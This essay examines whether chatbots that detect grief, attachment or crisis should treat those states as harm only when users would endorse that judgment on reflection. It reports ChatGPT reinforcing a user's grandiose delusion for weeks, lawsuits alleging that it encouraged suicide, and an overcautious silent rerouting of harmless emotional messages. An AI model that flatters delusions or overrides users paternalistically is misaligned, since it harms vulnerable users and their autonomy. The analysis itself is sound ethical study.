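# Anchoring AI harm judgments to what people would reflectively endorse

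## Why a system that detects distress needs a test for harm

Chatbots can infer grief, loneliness, anxiety or a growing dependence on the chatbot itself from what people write and when they write it. Developers have started to build such inferences into products that hundreds of millions of people use. Detecting these conditions more accurately does not settle whether they are bad for the person. Grief, homesickness and a guilty conscience hurt, yet people often want to keep them. A system that counted every painful or unusual state as harm would find more harm each time its detection improved.

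The endorsement check is a proposed limit on that growth. A state that a system detects would count as harm to a person only if that person, knowing the relevant facts and having reflected on them, would agree with the judgment. The rule is harder to apply than it looks, because the system will often have to work out for itself what the person would say.

### From a flag to an intervention

Suppose a widow talks to a chatbot about her husband every night. She goes over old holidays, copies out bits of his letters and sometimes cries as she types. She has left her choir and doesn't answer the phone. The system flags sorrow and withdrawal.

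At this point the system has made a claim about her psychology, and the claim can be factually wrong. Perhaps she left the choir because she dislikes the new conductor, and perhaps she sees her sister every morning and never mentions it. A *detected state* only describes her condition, while a *harm judgment* adds that the sorrow or the withdrawal is bad for her. Her messages are evidence of this too, but even a complete record of her evenings might not settle it, because the answer depends partly on what she cares about. Intervening is a further step, in which the system might change its tone, suggest a bereavement group, end the conversation early or contact her daughter. She could agree that her withdrawal is bad for her and still want the chatbot not to intervene.

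In real cases, these steps don't always happen together. In 2025, OpenAI's ChatGPT spent nearly a month encouraging a user named Allan Brooks to believe that the fate of the world was in his hands. Adler (2025), in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, went through more than a million words of the transcripts and found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag the messages ChatGPT sent him. OpenAI could therefore have detected the problem, but the conversations continued. Once Brooks had realised what was happening, he wrote to OpenAI's support staff about the "severe psychological impact" on him, which is a harm judgment from the person best placed to make it. The reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT called him.

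### Why finer detection lengthens the list of harms

In *Concept Creep*, Haslam (2016) argued that six of psychology's harm concepts (abuse, addiction, bullying, mental disorder, prejudice and trauma) had come to cover far more than they once did. A concept creeps horizontally when people apply it to new kinds of thing, and vertically when they apply it to milder instances of the old kind. In his clearest example, bullying, researchers in the 1970s used the word for aggression among children that was intentional, repeated and aimed at someone weaker. It later came to cover aggression among adults at work, shunning and online abuse (horizontal creep), and then single or unintended acts against people of equal standing (vertical creep).

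Haslam meant this as a description, and he thought the consequences were mixed. A broader concept of addiction lets people with serious gambling problems get help. But broader concepts of harm may also make people over-sensitive to small harms and make grave ones look trivial. *Development and validation of the Harm Concept Breadth Scale* describes the same tension as a political disagreement, in which one side thinks societies are noticing suffering they used to tolerate and the other thinks they are raising fragile and aggrieved people.

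Later evidence supports the thesis, with one large exception: official psychiatric diagnosis. *Concept Creep and Psychiatrization* (Haslam, Tse and De Deyne, 2021) reviews studies of how the words have changed, including an analysis of about 800,000 psychology abstracts from 1970 to 2018 in which several harm concepts became more frequent and broader. But a meta-analysis of studies that diagnosed the same people under successive editions of the American diagnostic manual, from 1980 to 2013, found no general loosening of the criteria, although attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, autism and some eating and substance use disorders did expand. Written criteria that change only when a committee revises them seem to have prevented some of the broadening that critics expected.

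A detector can expand in both of Haslam's directions. If its developer lowers the threshold, it flags milder sorrow. If the developer adds a category, it flags something it didn't look for before, such as attachment to a chatbot. Neither change requires a committee or a new edition of a manual. OpenAI has warned that its estimates of distress among users may change materially as it refines its "taxonomies", the internal guides that define the states it looks for.

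People also differ in how broadly they define harm, and they tend to be consistent across different kinds of harm. Haslam and colleagues report that people with an inclusive concept of bullying tend to have inclusive concepts of trauma and prejudice too. The widow and her daughter could therefore agree on every fact about those evenings and disagree on whether they are harmful. A system with one built-in concept of harm will favour one of their judgments, which is a reason to let the widow's own judgment count. But the same review also reports that people with narrower concepts of mental illness have less favourable attitudes to seeking help, so a system that defers to their concepts will sometimes miss people who could have been helped.

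Jack Williamson's novelette "With Folded Hands" (1947) describes an extreme case. Robots built "to serve and obey and guard men from harm" take over one human activity after another, because almost anything a person does carries some risk. They operate on the brains of people who object, and those people then report that they are happy.

### What OpenAI does at present

*Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) estimates that about 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. About 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, with some overlap among the groups. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* calculates that 0.15% of 900 million users is more than 1.35 million people a week. By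 September 2026, OpenAI claimed over a billion weekly users.

Few people would dispute that planning one's suicide is a bad state to be in. Attachment to a chatbot is less clear, and OpenAI's definition already includes some judgment about harm. The company separates healthy engagement from "concerning" use, such as exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of real relationships, well-being or obligations. Whether the widow belongs in that category depends on what "at the expense of" means in her case. She fits if she dropped her friends for the chatbot, but if they had drifted away during her husband's illness, it may be what she has left. OpenAI now routinely tests how new models handle emotional reliance, and it trains them to encourage contact with other people when a user says they prefer talking to an AI.

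OpenAI's first broad intervention drew complaints. In August 2025 the company had described its role in personal matters as "guiding—not deciding", according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI now says ChatGPT 'shouldn't give you an answer'*. A month later, *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that OpenAI would route some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a slower reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen. The routing went further than that. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT quietly switches to a stricter language model*, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT said that it applied to "sensitive or emotional topics" in general, message by message. Users learned of it only if they asked. A technical review found that harmless emotional or personal messages often went to the stricter model too, and critics called the practice patronising.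 The system acted on the emotion it detected without anyone first establishing that the emotion was harming anybody.

Deaths create pressure in the other direction. Sophie Rottenberg, who was 29, killed herself in February 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, which she had set up as a therapist called Harry. NPR reports that she had hidden the depth of her distress from her parents, her closest friend and her human therapist. She had told the chatbot that she was having suicidal thoughts and that they were making it harder for her to heal. Its reply included advice to seek professional help and a crisis line number. Her mother believes that without the chatbot she would have confided in someone who could act.

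Other families have gone to court. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* reports that the parents of Adam Raine, who was 16, allege that ChatGPT encouraged him to take his own life. OpenAI denies this and attributes the harm to his misuse of the product. A complaint by the parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old Lebanese boy, bears directly on intervention. They allege that he asked ChatGPT outright about ending his life 23 days before he died and that OpenAI alerted nobody, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). In October 2026, eight American states sued the company under their consumer protection laws, alleging that ChatGPT encourages paranoia and coaches people in suicide, according to Arab News' *Eight US states sue AI giant OpenAI*. These remain allegations, and OpenAI points to the protections it has added.

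By then OpenAI had introduced Trusted Contact. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes it as an optional feature that lets an adult name someone whom OpenAI may notify if its automated systems and trained reviewers detect signs of danger. The adult has to give permission first, and Chatterjee (2026) reported in *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find* that a person already in crisis may struggle to set it up. OpenAI also made its detection finer. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation into later ones, where a request might otherwise look innocent. OpenAI says it uses them only in rare, high-risk situations involving suicide, self-harm or harm to others, and reports that users had no meaningful preference between ordinary replies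 written with and without them.

In September 2026 OpenAI published a set of test conversations that goes well beyond emergencies to include everyday stress and difficult relationships. In *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), it wrote that such conversations call for "respect for people's agency". The widow's evenings fall within this wider range, where the case for intervening is much weaker than in a suicidal crisis.

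### What a detector that is right 95% of the time would flag

Rare states are hard to detect reliably, even before anyone asks about harm. Suppose that 1,500 of one million users (0.15%) are in some state, and that a detector correctly classifies 95% of the people in that state and 95% of the people who are not.

| | In the state | Not in the state | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,425 | 49,925 | 51,350 |
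| Not flagged | 75 | 948,575 | 948,650 |
| All | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |

The detector finds 1,425 of the 1,500. It also flags 5% of everyone else, and because everyone else is such a large group, that 5% swamps the correct flags. The share of flags that are correct is

(0.0015 × 0.95) / (0.0015 × 0.95 + 0.9985 × 0.05) ≈ 0.028,

or about 2.8%. Some 97 of every 100 people whom the system flags are not in the state at all. For even half of the flags to be correct, the detector would have to be right on about 99.86% of the people who are not in the state.

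The 95% figure is an illustration. OpenAI's real detector must do better or correct for its errors, because a system that flagged 5% of unaffected users could not produce a raw estimate as low as 0.15%. OpenAI gives no error rates, but it acknowledges that it has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of the dangerous conversations. It compares the problem to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

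The more states a system looks for, the more people it wrongly flags. If it looks for twenty states and raises a false alarm on 5% of unaffected people for each, a person in none of those states has a 64% chance of at least one flag, assuming the errors are independent. Real errors would overlap, so the figure would be lower, but it would still rise with each state a developer adds.

Developers can do a lot about these errors. They can gather more context, apply a second test to everyone the first one flags, or have trained people review the flags, as OpenAI does before it notifies a trusted contact. They can also match the response to the reliability of the flag, since showing a helpline number to forty people who do not need it does little harm, while telephoning their daughters would do more.

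### Right about the state, wrong about the harm

None of those remedies helps the widow, because the system correctly detected that she is sorrowful and has withdrawn. If it makes a mistake, it does so afterwards, when it classifies her sorrow as bad for her.

The size of this further error depends on how many people in a given state would agree that it is harming them. If only half would agree, even a perfect detector would produce harm judgments that are wrong half the time by those people's own standards. With the detector in the table and the same 50% share, the two errors compound, and only about 1.4% of flags would pick out a person who was in the state and regarded it as harmful. The true share may be high for suicidal planning, but it could be a good deal lower for attachment to a chatbot. OpenAI's estimates count people who show signs of attachment but don't indicate how many of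 them would consider it harmful.

Researchers at OpenAI and M.I.T. followed 981 people for a month, and The New York Times reported in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* that those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This finding is weak grounds for a system to treat the widow's nightly conversations as harmful, because an average over nearly a thousand people reveals little about any one of them, and the pattern could arise because unhappy people use the chatbot more. She also can't learn from a study of outcomes how to weigh an evening spent with her husband's memory against an evening at choir practice.

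When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, people who had grown attached to the older model complained that the new one was cold, and the company made it warmer, according to The Decoder. Their complaints are weak evidence that they would reject the claim that their attachment was harmful. A complaint made in the first days of a loss is hardly a considered judgment, and people also protest at losing things that are bad for them. But the complaints do show that a developer cannot assume attached users would agree that they are being harmed.

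### The endorsement check and its two failures

The test applies to the harm judgment and does not change how the system detects distress. A detected state counts as harm to a person only if that person would *ratify* the judgment, meaning agree that the state harms them, under stated conditions of information and reflection.

"Only if" makes ratification a necessary condition. If the widow would not ratify the judgment that her sorrow is harm, the system may not make that judgment, however confident it is that she is sorrowful. If she would ratify it, the judgment passes the test but could still be wrong, because she could be mistaken about herself. Nor would her ratification give anyone permission to intervene, which is a separate matter with its own rules, some of which the laboratories have put in writing. The result also depends heavily on the stated conditions, since what she says in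 tears at midnight may differ from what she would say after a week's thought, and philosophers disagree about which answer has authority.

The rule covers only harm to the person whose state is being judged. OpenAI's systems also look for signs that a user may hurt somebody else, and it would be absurd to require the user's agreement before acting on that danger. The rule also leaves room for kind suggestions that don't depend on judging that the user is being harmed. A chatbot can mention a bereavement group to the widow just as it might mention a concert.

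A check of this kind can fail in either direction. A *false yes* occurs when the system wrongly concludes that the widow would ratify. Since only this check was keeping the flag from leading to an intervention, the system may then steer her off the subject of her husband or contact her daughter, with added confidence that she would want this on reflection. Users whose messages OpenAI rerouted could complain that the company had overruled them. A false yes makes that complaint harder, because the record presents the intervention as the person's own considered wish. The widow may also learn to write more guardedly, which would give the system less evidence if her state became dangerous.

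A *false no* occurs when the person would ratify the judgment of harm but the system concludes that they wouldn't. Suppose the widow would say, if she thought it over, that the evenings have become a way of hiding and have left her worse off. When the chatbot raises the matter, she says she is fine, the system treats this as her settled view, and she withdraws further with nobody checking on her. The danger is clearer in cases of delusion. Midway through his month with ChatGPT, Allan Brooks might well have denied that anything was wrong. A system that took him at his word would have let the harm continue, even though he himself called it harm soon afterwards.

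At least one of the deaths described above involved a different kind of failure. Rottenberg had told the chatbot that her suicidal thoughts were getting in the way of her recovery. By her own account they were harming her, so the judgment of harm would have passed an endorsement check. The failure came later, in the choice of response. Still, the cases show how serious the consequences could be if the check wrongly answered no, and they explain why a developer facing dozens of lawsuits might prefer to presume a yes whenever it is in doubt. There is a strong argument for that presumption with suicidal intent, because the harm from a missed case may be irreversible. Applied to grief, it would bring back the paternalism that the check was supposed to restrain, since most of the people it flagged would be in no danger and many would want to be left to mourn.

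## What it means to endorse a harm judgment on reflection

An endorsement check requires deciding which of the widow's possible answers counts. Philosophers, economists and AI researchers have proposed several standards for this. Under all of them, the person is the judge of her own good, but they differ in how much we should imagine her improved before she answers.

### Seven standards

The least demanding standard is the person's present view. The system asks the widow tonight whether her sorrow is harming her and takes her answer as final. Few philosophers think this is enough, because people often want things because of false beliefs, and those things may not benefit them. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, imagines a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart and doesn't know that the marriage would be doomed. He adds that someone may have no wish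 to eat pineapple and yet love it on trying it, so present wishes can also leave out things that would benefit a person.

A natural repair is to ask for her view once she has the relevant facts. Perhaps the widow believes that her friends have given up on her, when in fact her voicemail is full. On learning this, she might decide that her withdrawal has been a mistake. The philosopher Richard Brandt proposed a strict version, called cognitive psychotherapy, in which a person confronts a desire with the relevant information. As Murphy (1999) quotes him, a desire is irrational if it cannot survive "clear and repeated judgments about established facts". The widow still makes the judgment, with her own temperament. But much depends on which facts count as relevant, and her sister and a bereavement counsellor would draw up different lists.

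Peter Railton's standard replaces her with a much better informed adviser. Railton's essay *Facts and Values* (2003, first published in 1986) is about what makes a life good for the person living it, leaving morality aside. *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) quotes the construction from a companion article. The construction starts with an actual person, A, and turns her into A+ by giving her unlimited powers of thought and imagination, along with full knowledge of her body and mind, her circumstances and her history. The standard is what A+ would want A to want if she were in A's actual position, not what A+ wants for herself. For example, a fully informed widow would not want to see a bereavement counsellor, because she would already know everything a counsellor could tell her, but she might well want the actual widow to see one.

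To turn this into a test for harm, a system would have to estimate whether A+ would want the widow to want to be rid of her sorrow. Full-information theories of this kind, which Loeb (1995) called "enormously popular", leave a lot of room for people to be wrong about their own good. Zhuang's *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* describes Railton as holding that facts about a person's good are natural facts that don't depend on anyone's opinion. On this view, the widow could be wrong about her own good all her life.

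Harry Frankfurt's standard doesn't require a person to learn new facts. In "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), he distinguished ordinary desires from desires about desires. One addict craves a drug and wishes the craving didn't move him, while another has the same craving and is content to act on it. Only the first is at odds with himself. Frankfurt was writing about the will, but the idea extends to emotions. For a grieving widow, the test would be whether she wants to be someone who grieves as she does. If she is sad and thinks she ought to be, she isn't at odds with herself. A critic can reply that a desire about a desire is still only a desire, and that she may have absorbed her idea of how a widow should behave without examining it.

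John Christman dealt with that worry by looking at how the attitude arose. In "Autonomy and Personal History" (1991), he argued that a desire is a person's own if she didn't resist its development when she paid attention to it, or wouldn't have resisted if she had paid attention. Her reflection has to be minimally rational and free of self-deception, and she must not have failed to resist because something kept her from reflecting. In later work he asked whether she would feel alienated from the attitude after considering its history. If the widow learned that her evenings with the chatbot grew longer because it ended every reply with another question about her husband, she might not mind, or she might disown the habit.

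In *Nudge* (2008), the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein defended small changes to how institutions present choices, such as enrolling employees in a pension plan unless they opt out. They required that the changes leave people better off "as judged by themselves". They meant this condition to limit paternalism, so it closely resembles the endorsement check. But it leaves open when people should make the judgment, and their answer may change over time, as when an employee resents her smaller pay packet this month but is grateful at 65 that she saved.

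The most ambitious standard comes from *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), which proposed that a superintelligent AI should act on what people would wish if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had matured together. In its simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in one sense Fred wants box B.

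In a harder example, Fred decides to kill a man called Steve. Fred says Steve hurts people and has to be stopped, but in fact he hates Steve, and he also hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Yudkowsky would not count the killing among the things Fred really wants, because a Fred with less hatred would be horrified by it. A person's ideals can therefore rule out some of her present desires, whereas Brandt's test rules out a desire only when the facts themselves remove it. The full proposal concerns humanity as a whole and looks for wishes on which many people strongly agree, but only its treatment of individuals bears on whether the widow's sorrow is harming her.

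Yudkowsky also used three terms, which he called ad hoc, to describe how such an extrapolation can become unreliable. *Spread* is how unpredictable the result is, *muddle* is how much the person's wishes contradict each other, and *distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as she is now. At short distance, she would readily agree once someone explained it. At medium distance, she would need long education and argument, and at long distance, she would find the result incomprehensible.

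### Six hard cases

The widow can be compared with five other people. A young man from a strict church feels guilty every day about sexual thoughts his church regards as sinful, and he believes he should feel guilty. A nurse has been angry for months that her hospital underpays its migrant staff, and she sleeps badly. A woman whose family kept her out of school and paid work is content and hopes for nothing else. A man with bipolar disorder has slept three hours a night since Monday, feels brilliant and plans to put his savings into a restaurant. *Remaining True to Ourselves* (Franklin-Hall, 2024) describes Ms. Bell, who has fairly advanced dementia and takes real joy in giving away family heirlooms she once cared about keeping.

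In each case, the proposed harm judgment is that the state is bad for the person in it. For Ms. Bell, the state is the change in what she cares about. The table shows whether each person would probably ratify that judgment under each standard. The answers are inferences from the standards, and different details in the cases could reverse several of them.

| Standard | Grief | Religious guilt | Anger at injustice | Contentment with deprivation | Start of a manic episode | Dementia with changed values |
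|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present view | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| View given the relevant facts | No for the sorrow, perhaps for the withdrawal | Depends which facts are relevant | Probably no | Perhaps | No, while elated | No, if she can follow them |
| Railton's informed adviser | Depends what the evenings do for her | Depends whether the faith is true | Depends whether anger helps her | Probably yes | Yes | Unclear whose values the adviser has |
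| Frankfurt's higher-order endorsement | No | No | No | No | No | No clear answer |
| Christman's test of origins | Probably no | Depends how he came by it | No | Probably yes | Yes | No answer if she can't review her past |
| Thaler and Sunstein's "as judged by themselves" | No now, uncertain later | Depends whether he keeps his faith | No now, uncertain later | No now, perhaps yes if her life changes | No now, yes before and after | No now, yes by her former values |
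| Yudkowsky's extrapolation | Probably no | Depends who he wishes to be | Depends whether she hopes to be less angry | Probably yes, at medium distance | Yes | Depends which values it starts from |

None of the people in the table would endorse the harm judgment tonight. A system that relied on their present views would treat the man heading into mania exactly as it treats the nurse, which is the main reason to want some reflection before a person's answer counts.

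Facts alone are not enough to correct the man's judgment, because his elation affects how he weighs them. If someone reminds him that his last two episodes began with a week of short nights, he will probably answer that this time is different. Counting only what people would say when calm raises another problem, because a calm widow is no longer the person whose grief is in question, and she may have forgotten what it was for. A calm nurse might likewise care less than she should about her colleagues' pay.

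A better fix is to check whether the person's judgment is impaired in general. While elated, the man misreads prices, risks and other people's faces, which someone could establish without deciding whether elation is bad. The widow can still follow a bank statement and spot a weak argument. The man also agrees before and after his episodes that they harm him, and disagrees only while elated.

The contented woman has what Jon Elster, in *Sour Grapes* (1983), called an adaptive preference: she has adjusted her wants to what is available. A system that looks for distress would never flag her, because she has none. Frankfurt's standard is weak here too, since the same upbringing shaped both her desires and her opinion of them. Christman's test does better, because she might disown her contentment on learning that it grew out of having no alternatives. But everyone adjusts their hopes to some extent.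 A man of forty who no longer minds that he will never be a dancer has adapted, and there is nothing wrong with that. The woman could learn exactly how her contentment arose and still decide to keep it.

Whether the young man's guilt is warranted depends on a disputed fact, which is whether there is a God who objects to his thoughts. Railton's adviser knows everything, so he would know the answer, but no chatbot can supply it. Its developer has to decide whether the relevant facts include the church's teaching, and may do so without noticing. The guilt will look like an accurate response if the developer includes the teaching, and like a symptom if the developer leaves theology out.

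Railton's and Yudkowsky's standards also differ on the nurse's anger. Railton's adviser might want her to keep campaigning but let go of the anger, if it only makes her lose sleep. Under Yudkowsky's standard, the answer depends on her ideals. She may hope to fight without hating anyone, as Fred does, or regard her anger as something she owes the people she works with.

Even specialists disagree about Ms. Bell's case, and Franklin-Hall sets out the main positions. Rebecca Dresser ties a patient's interests to what he can still care about, which would make the heirlooms irrelevant to Ms. Bell now. Ronald Dworkin defers to a person's former convictions once she no longer has a sense of her life as a whole. Agnieszka Jaworska gives the person's present view authority for longer. In her earlier work, it keeps that authority as long as the person can still value things in a modest way, and in her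 later work, as long as the person can still care about them.

Franklin-Hall's own proposal depends on whether Ms. Bell can still understand what she used to value and why. If she can, she has changed her mind; if she can't, the old value is her last authentic verdict, though what she enjoys now also matters. When her daughter reminds her what the heirlooms meant, Ms. Bell tends to make a joke and change the subject. She may have moved on, or she may be unable to follow, and someone reading a transcript couldn't tell which. Railton's standard doesn't help, because giving Ms. Bell unlimited powers of thought removes the dementia without settling which of her values the restored woman should hold.

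### Can anyone know enough to be the judge?

The informed adviser has to know each possible life vividly, but having some kinds of knowledge rules out having others. Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), argued that a single point of view may be unable to take in all the lives a person could lead. If the adviser samples them one after another, the early ones change how the later ones feel. If she forgets each life before starting the next and then recovers all the memories together, there is little reason to trust her reaction to the shock. In the contented woman's case, the adviser can know the contentment from the inside only if she doesn't feel the lack of schooling, but she has to feel that lack to know what schooling would have given the woman.

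Rosati (1995) called these theories "Ideal Advisor" accounts and raised two objections to them, which Norlin (1995) summarises in a review. One is about the adviser's authority. Suppose a woman freely points out her friends' faults and lacks the empathy to see how this hurts them. Her adviser needs empathy to understand her situation fully, and will then care about things that she doesn't. She has no more reason to obey this adviser than someone who hates chocolate has to order chocolate pie because an imaginary chocolate-loving self would like it.

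Rosati's other objection is that the adviser may be impossible. To compare a life of sympathy with a life of determined insensitivity, the adviser would have to appreciate each from the inside. Someone who could do both would be so changeable that she would have no personality of her own on which to base a preference.

Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that the adviser is hard to imagine, not that she is impossible. More usefully, he points out that the objections apply only if "full information" means everything there is to know about the options, and lose most of their force if it means everything the person is capable of knowing. Rosati herself writes of "ordinary optimal conditions", in which a person is free of emotional distress and aware of the available information. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers the objection about authority by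 counting personal ideals among a person's motives. On this view, a tactless woman who would like to be kinder has a reason to listen to an empathetic adviser, but Beaulieu's answer gives no such reason to a tactless woman who lacks that wish.

Defenders of the endorsement check can give up the all-knowing adviser with little loss. No developer could build her, and a chatbot needs narrower judgments than a ranking of whole lives. The widow can consider whether her withdrawal is bad for her using the facts she is able to grasp. Rosati's condition that the person be "free of emotional distress" would also have to be dropped, because under it grieving people could never judge their own grief.

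### Why improve on the actual person at all?

David Enoch's "Why Idealize?" (2005), as Sobel describes it in his reply, raises a more basic objection. Someone who wants to know the time has good reason to charge her watch's battery, because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading determined the time, charging the battery would be pointless. Similarly, if there is an independent fact about what is good for her, it makes sense to inform her before consulting her desires. But the theories Enoch criticizes claim that her desires *make* things good for her, so it is unclear why her actual desires aren't enough. Enoch suspected that philosophers appeal to informed desires because appealing to actual ones leads to embarrassing conclusions. He exempted theories that openly aim to revise ordinary thinking about value.

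Sobel answers with the example of finding out which flavour of ice cream someone likes best. A careful taster clears her palate between spoonfuls, stays equally hungry throughout and varies the order. No flavour is correct apart from what she likes, but these precautions make sure that she is responding to the ice cream and not to a lingering taste of toothpaste. Information does the same for larger choices by letting her desires respond to what the options are really like.

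This is a good reason to tell the widow about her voicemail, but a weaker reason to calm her down, resolve her inconsistencies or consult the person she wishes she were. Those changes alter the person judging, while Sobel's reasoning covers only her knowledge of what she is judging. It therefore fits Brandt's and Railton's accounts better than Frankfurt's or Yudkowsky's.

The endorsement check is a rule for a machine, so its defender has more options than either philosopher. If harm depends on what the person cares about, the defender can use Sobel's answer. If harm is an independent fact, the defender can use Enoch's watch analogy and argue that an informed widow detects what is bad for her more reliably than an uninformed one. But some people judge this poorly even when informed, and someone else may judge it better. The defender must therefore also argue that the chatbot is not a better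 judge than the widow.

Yudkowsky thought that people shouldn't extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond the point where the friend would readily agree, because their predictions are unreliable and their urge to run other people's lives is strong. If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, they should treat that answer as final. Yudkowsky expected different precautions to apply to a superintelligence, but a chatbot that knows the widow only from her late-night messages has at least as much reason for caution as a friend does.

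### Two careful routes to different answers

Suppose the young man spends a year reflecting on his guilt. In one version, he talks mostly to a patient priest and reads Augustine, and by the end he regards his guilt as a sign that his conscience works. In another, he talks to friends who have left the church and reads about how guilt works, and by the end he regards it as an injury. In both versions, nobody lies to him, he reasons carefully, and he is glad to have reflected the way he did.

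He approves of both routes, so his approval can't settle which year was better. He can't settle it in advance either if he is already torn between the priest and the friends. A better informed version of him might choose, but that version would also have become informed by some route. Arbital's *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes the same problem in machines. Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill, and an AI that cared only about paperclips would refuse to be made to care about anything else. Each would keep its values after examining them, so more intelligence wouldn't correct either one, and the believer and the former believer could be in the same position.

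This means the check may have no single answer for what he would say on reflection. A system that can choose how he reflects could also choose which answer he reaches.

The difficulty doesn't arise in every case, since almost any fair route of reflection would lead the man with bipolar disorder to call his episode harmful. When different routes lead to different judgments, a defender can say that reflection hasn't endorsed the harm judgment and leave the young man's guilt alone. Yudkowsky took a similar view of unpredictable wishes. He proposed that an AI should keep people's options open where their future decisions are unsettled, and that an early version should leave the problem pending, ask a programmer or shut itself down if it finds people's wishes too chaotic. The forum essay *CEV* points to another reason to stay close to the actual person, which is that wishes become harder to reconcile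 the further anyone extrapolates them.

Yudkowsky's rule that a system should listen more readily for "no" than for "yes" is less helpful than it seems, because it doesn't settle which "no" to heed. An imagined future widow might object to interference, while an imagined future patient might shout at himself to stop before he signs the lease.

Any imagined self should also have only limited authority. If the young man learned that a year with his friends would lead him to reject his guilt, he could reasonably take that as a reason either to spend the year with them or to avoid them. He can consider a prediction of what he would come to think, but he still has to make up his mind.

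### Now, or with hindsight?

Even when a person reflects carefully using a single method, it is unclear when their answer should count. Nagaraj (2025), in *A comment on "Algorithms as a Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium"*, discusses a proposal to use AI to bring people to the point where a choice fits their deeply held values and needs no more thought. He supports the aim but doubts that this point is stable, because a choice can pass every test of reflection at the time and still look like a mistake to the same person at seventy. He asks whether welfare should depend on the immediate endorsement or the later reappraisal. He calls for a rule that balances respect for people's considered preferences against narrow grounds for intervening when their errors are predictable, but doesn't propose one.

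Nagaraj offers a small simulation in which he biased an AI agent towards a luxury car. The agent resisted a general message about practicality but changed its choice when prompted to reflect on its own values. Nagaraj describes this as a finger exercise. He had decided in advance which car matched the agent's reflective view, but the hard part with a real person is that nobody knows which choice they would endorse on reflection.

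A person judging in hindsight has the advantage of knowing how things turned out, but the events she learned from have also changed her. The widow may look back on these evenings as wasted time if she remarries happily, or treasure them if she lives alone for the next twenty years. Either judgment would be sincere and well informed, and tonight's sorrow would be the same in both cases. Hindsight also comes too late to guide a decision, so a system could use it only by predicting it, and agreement that follows an unwanted intervention raises further problems.

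It is more defensible to let present reflection decide and to treat a forecast of later regret as one of the facts to weigh. If many bereaved people wish they had gone back to their friends sooner, the chatbot could tell the widow so, and she could take it into account. The man with the restaurant plan is different because he can't weigh such a forecast this week. He will almost certainly see the lease as a disaster within a month or two, as he has seen earlier ones, and he may not get the money back.

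### Harm that the person would never acknowledge

Some philosophers reject the whole approach. Plant (2025), in *Life satisfaction and its discontents*, defines subjectivism as the view that individuals decide what makes their lives go well, and concludes that it is implausible. On an objective view, certain things, usually including knowledge, achievement and close relationships, are good for people whatever they think of them. The woman whose family kept her out of school has then lost something important even if no amount of reflection would lead her to see it, and her inability to see it may be part of the loss.

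In Franklin-Hall's other example, Mr. Amato, who has Alzheimer's disease, walks half-dressed around the common areas of his care home. He is reasonably content and doesn't seem to mind. His children are disturbed because he used to think privacy and propriety were part of living with dignity. Someone who thinks indignity is bad for people will say that he is being harmed and that asking him would not reveal the harm.

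The usual answer is that a person's good can't be wholly foreign to her. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* gives this as the intuition behind desire-based theories. Dworkin defended a version of it while accepting that some things are objectively valuable. His endorsement thesis is that nothing improves a person's life in itself unless she endorses its value at some level. On this view, an atheist forced to pray gains nothing from the prayer itself, even if prayer is valuable. But philosophers disagree about this too. Sarch (2010) examined five of Rosati's arguments for the weaker claim that a thing can benefit a person in itself only if she is capable of caring about it, and found that all five fail.

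Even if Dworkin is right, his thesis is about benefits, and the endorsement check needs a matching claim about harms, which is harder to believe. A baby in pain is badly off despite having no view about it. Allan Brooks was plausibly being harmed during his weeks with ChatGPT before he could see it, and he would have been harmed even if he had never recovered enough to say so. The endorsement check therefore looks false as a theory of what harm is.

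A defender of the check can concede this by narrowing its claim: a system may *treat* a state as harm only if the person would ratify that judgment, though some harms may go unratified. The case for this rule rests on comparing its errors with those of an objective list of harms. Somebody would have to write the list, and the system would then apply it to hundreds of millions of people who disagree about religion, family and how long to mourn. The check misses some real harms but avoids imposing one answer on everyone. It also leaves relatives, doctors and legislators free to make judgments that the chatbot may not, so Mr. Amato's children can still ask the home to find him a dressing gown.

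The drawback mainly affects people like the contented woman, whom others may already have neglected. The defender can reduce it, because offering information doesn't require a harm judgment. A chatbot can mention that an evening school near her takes adults, or that the law allows her to keep her own wages, without deciding that her contentment is bad for her.

### What the defender would have to write down

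"On reflection" is too vague to build into a product, but the objections suggest how a developer might make it more precise. The person should have the facts that bear on the harm judgment, in terms she can follow, including how the state came about and what part the system played in it. She should have days to think if waiting is safe. Her judgment should be sound by some test that doesn't depend on her opinion of the state. She should reach much the same answer through any fair process of reflection, and when someone explains that answer to her in ordinary conditions, she should readily recognise it as her own.

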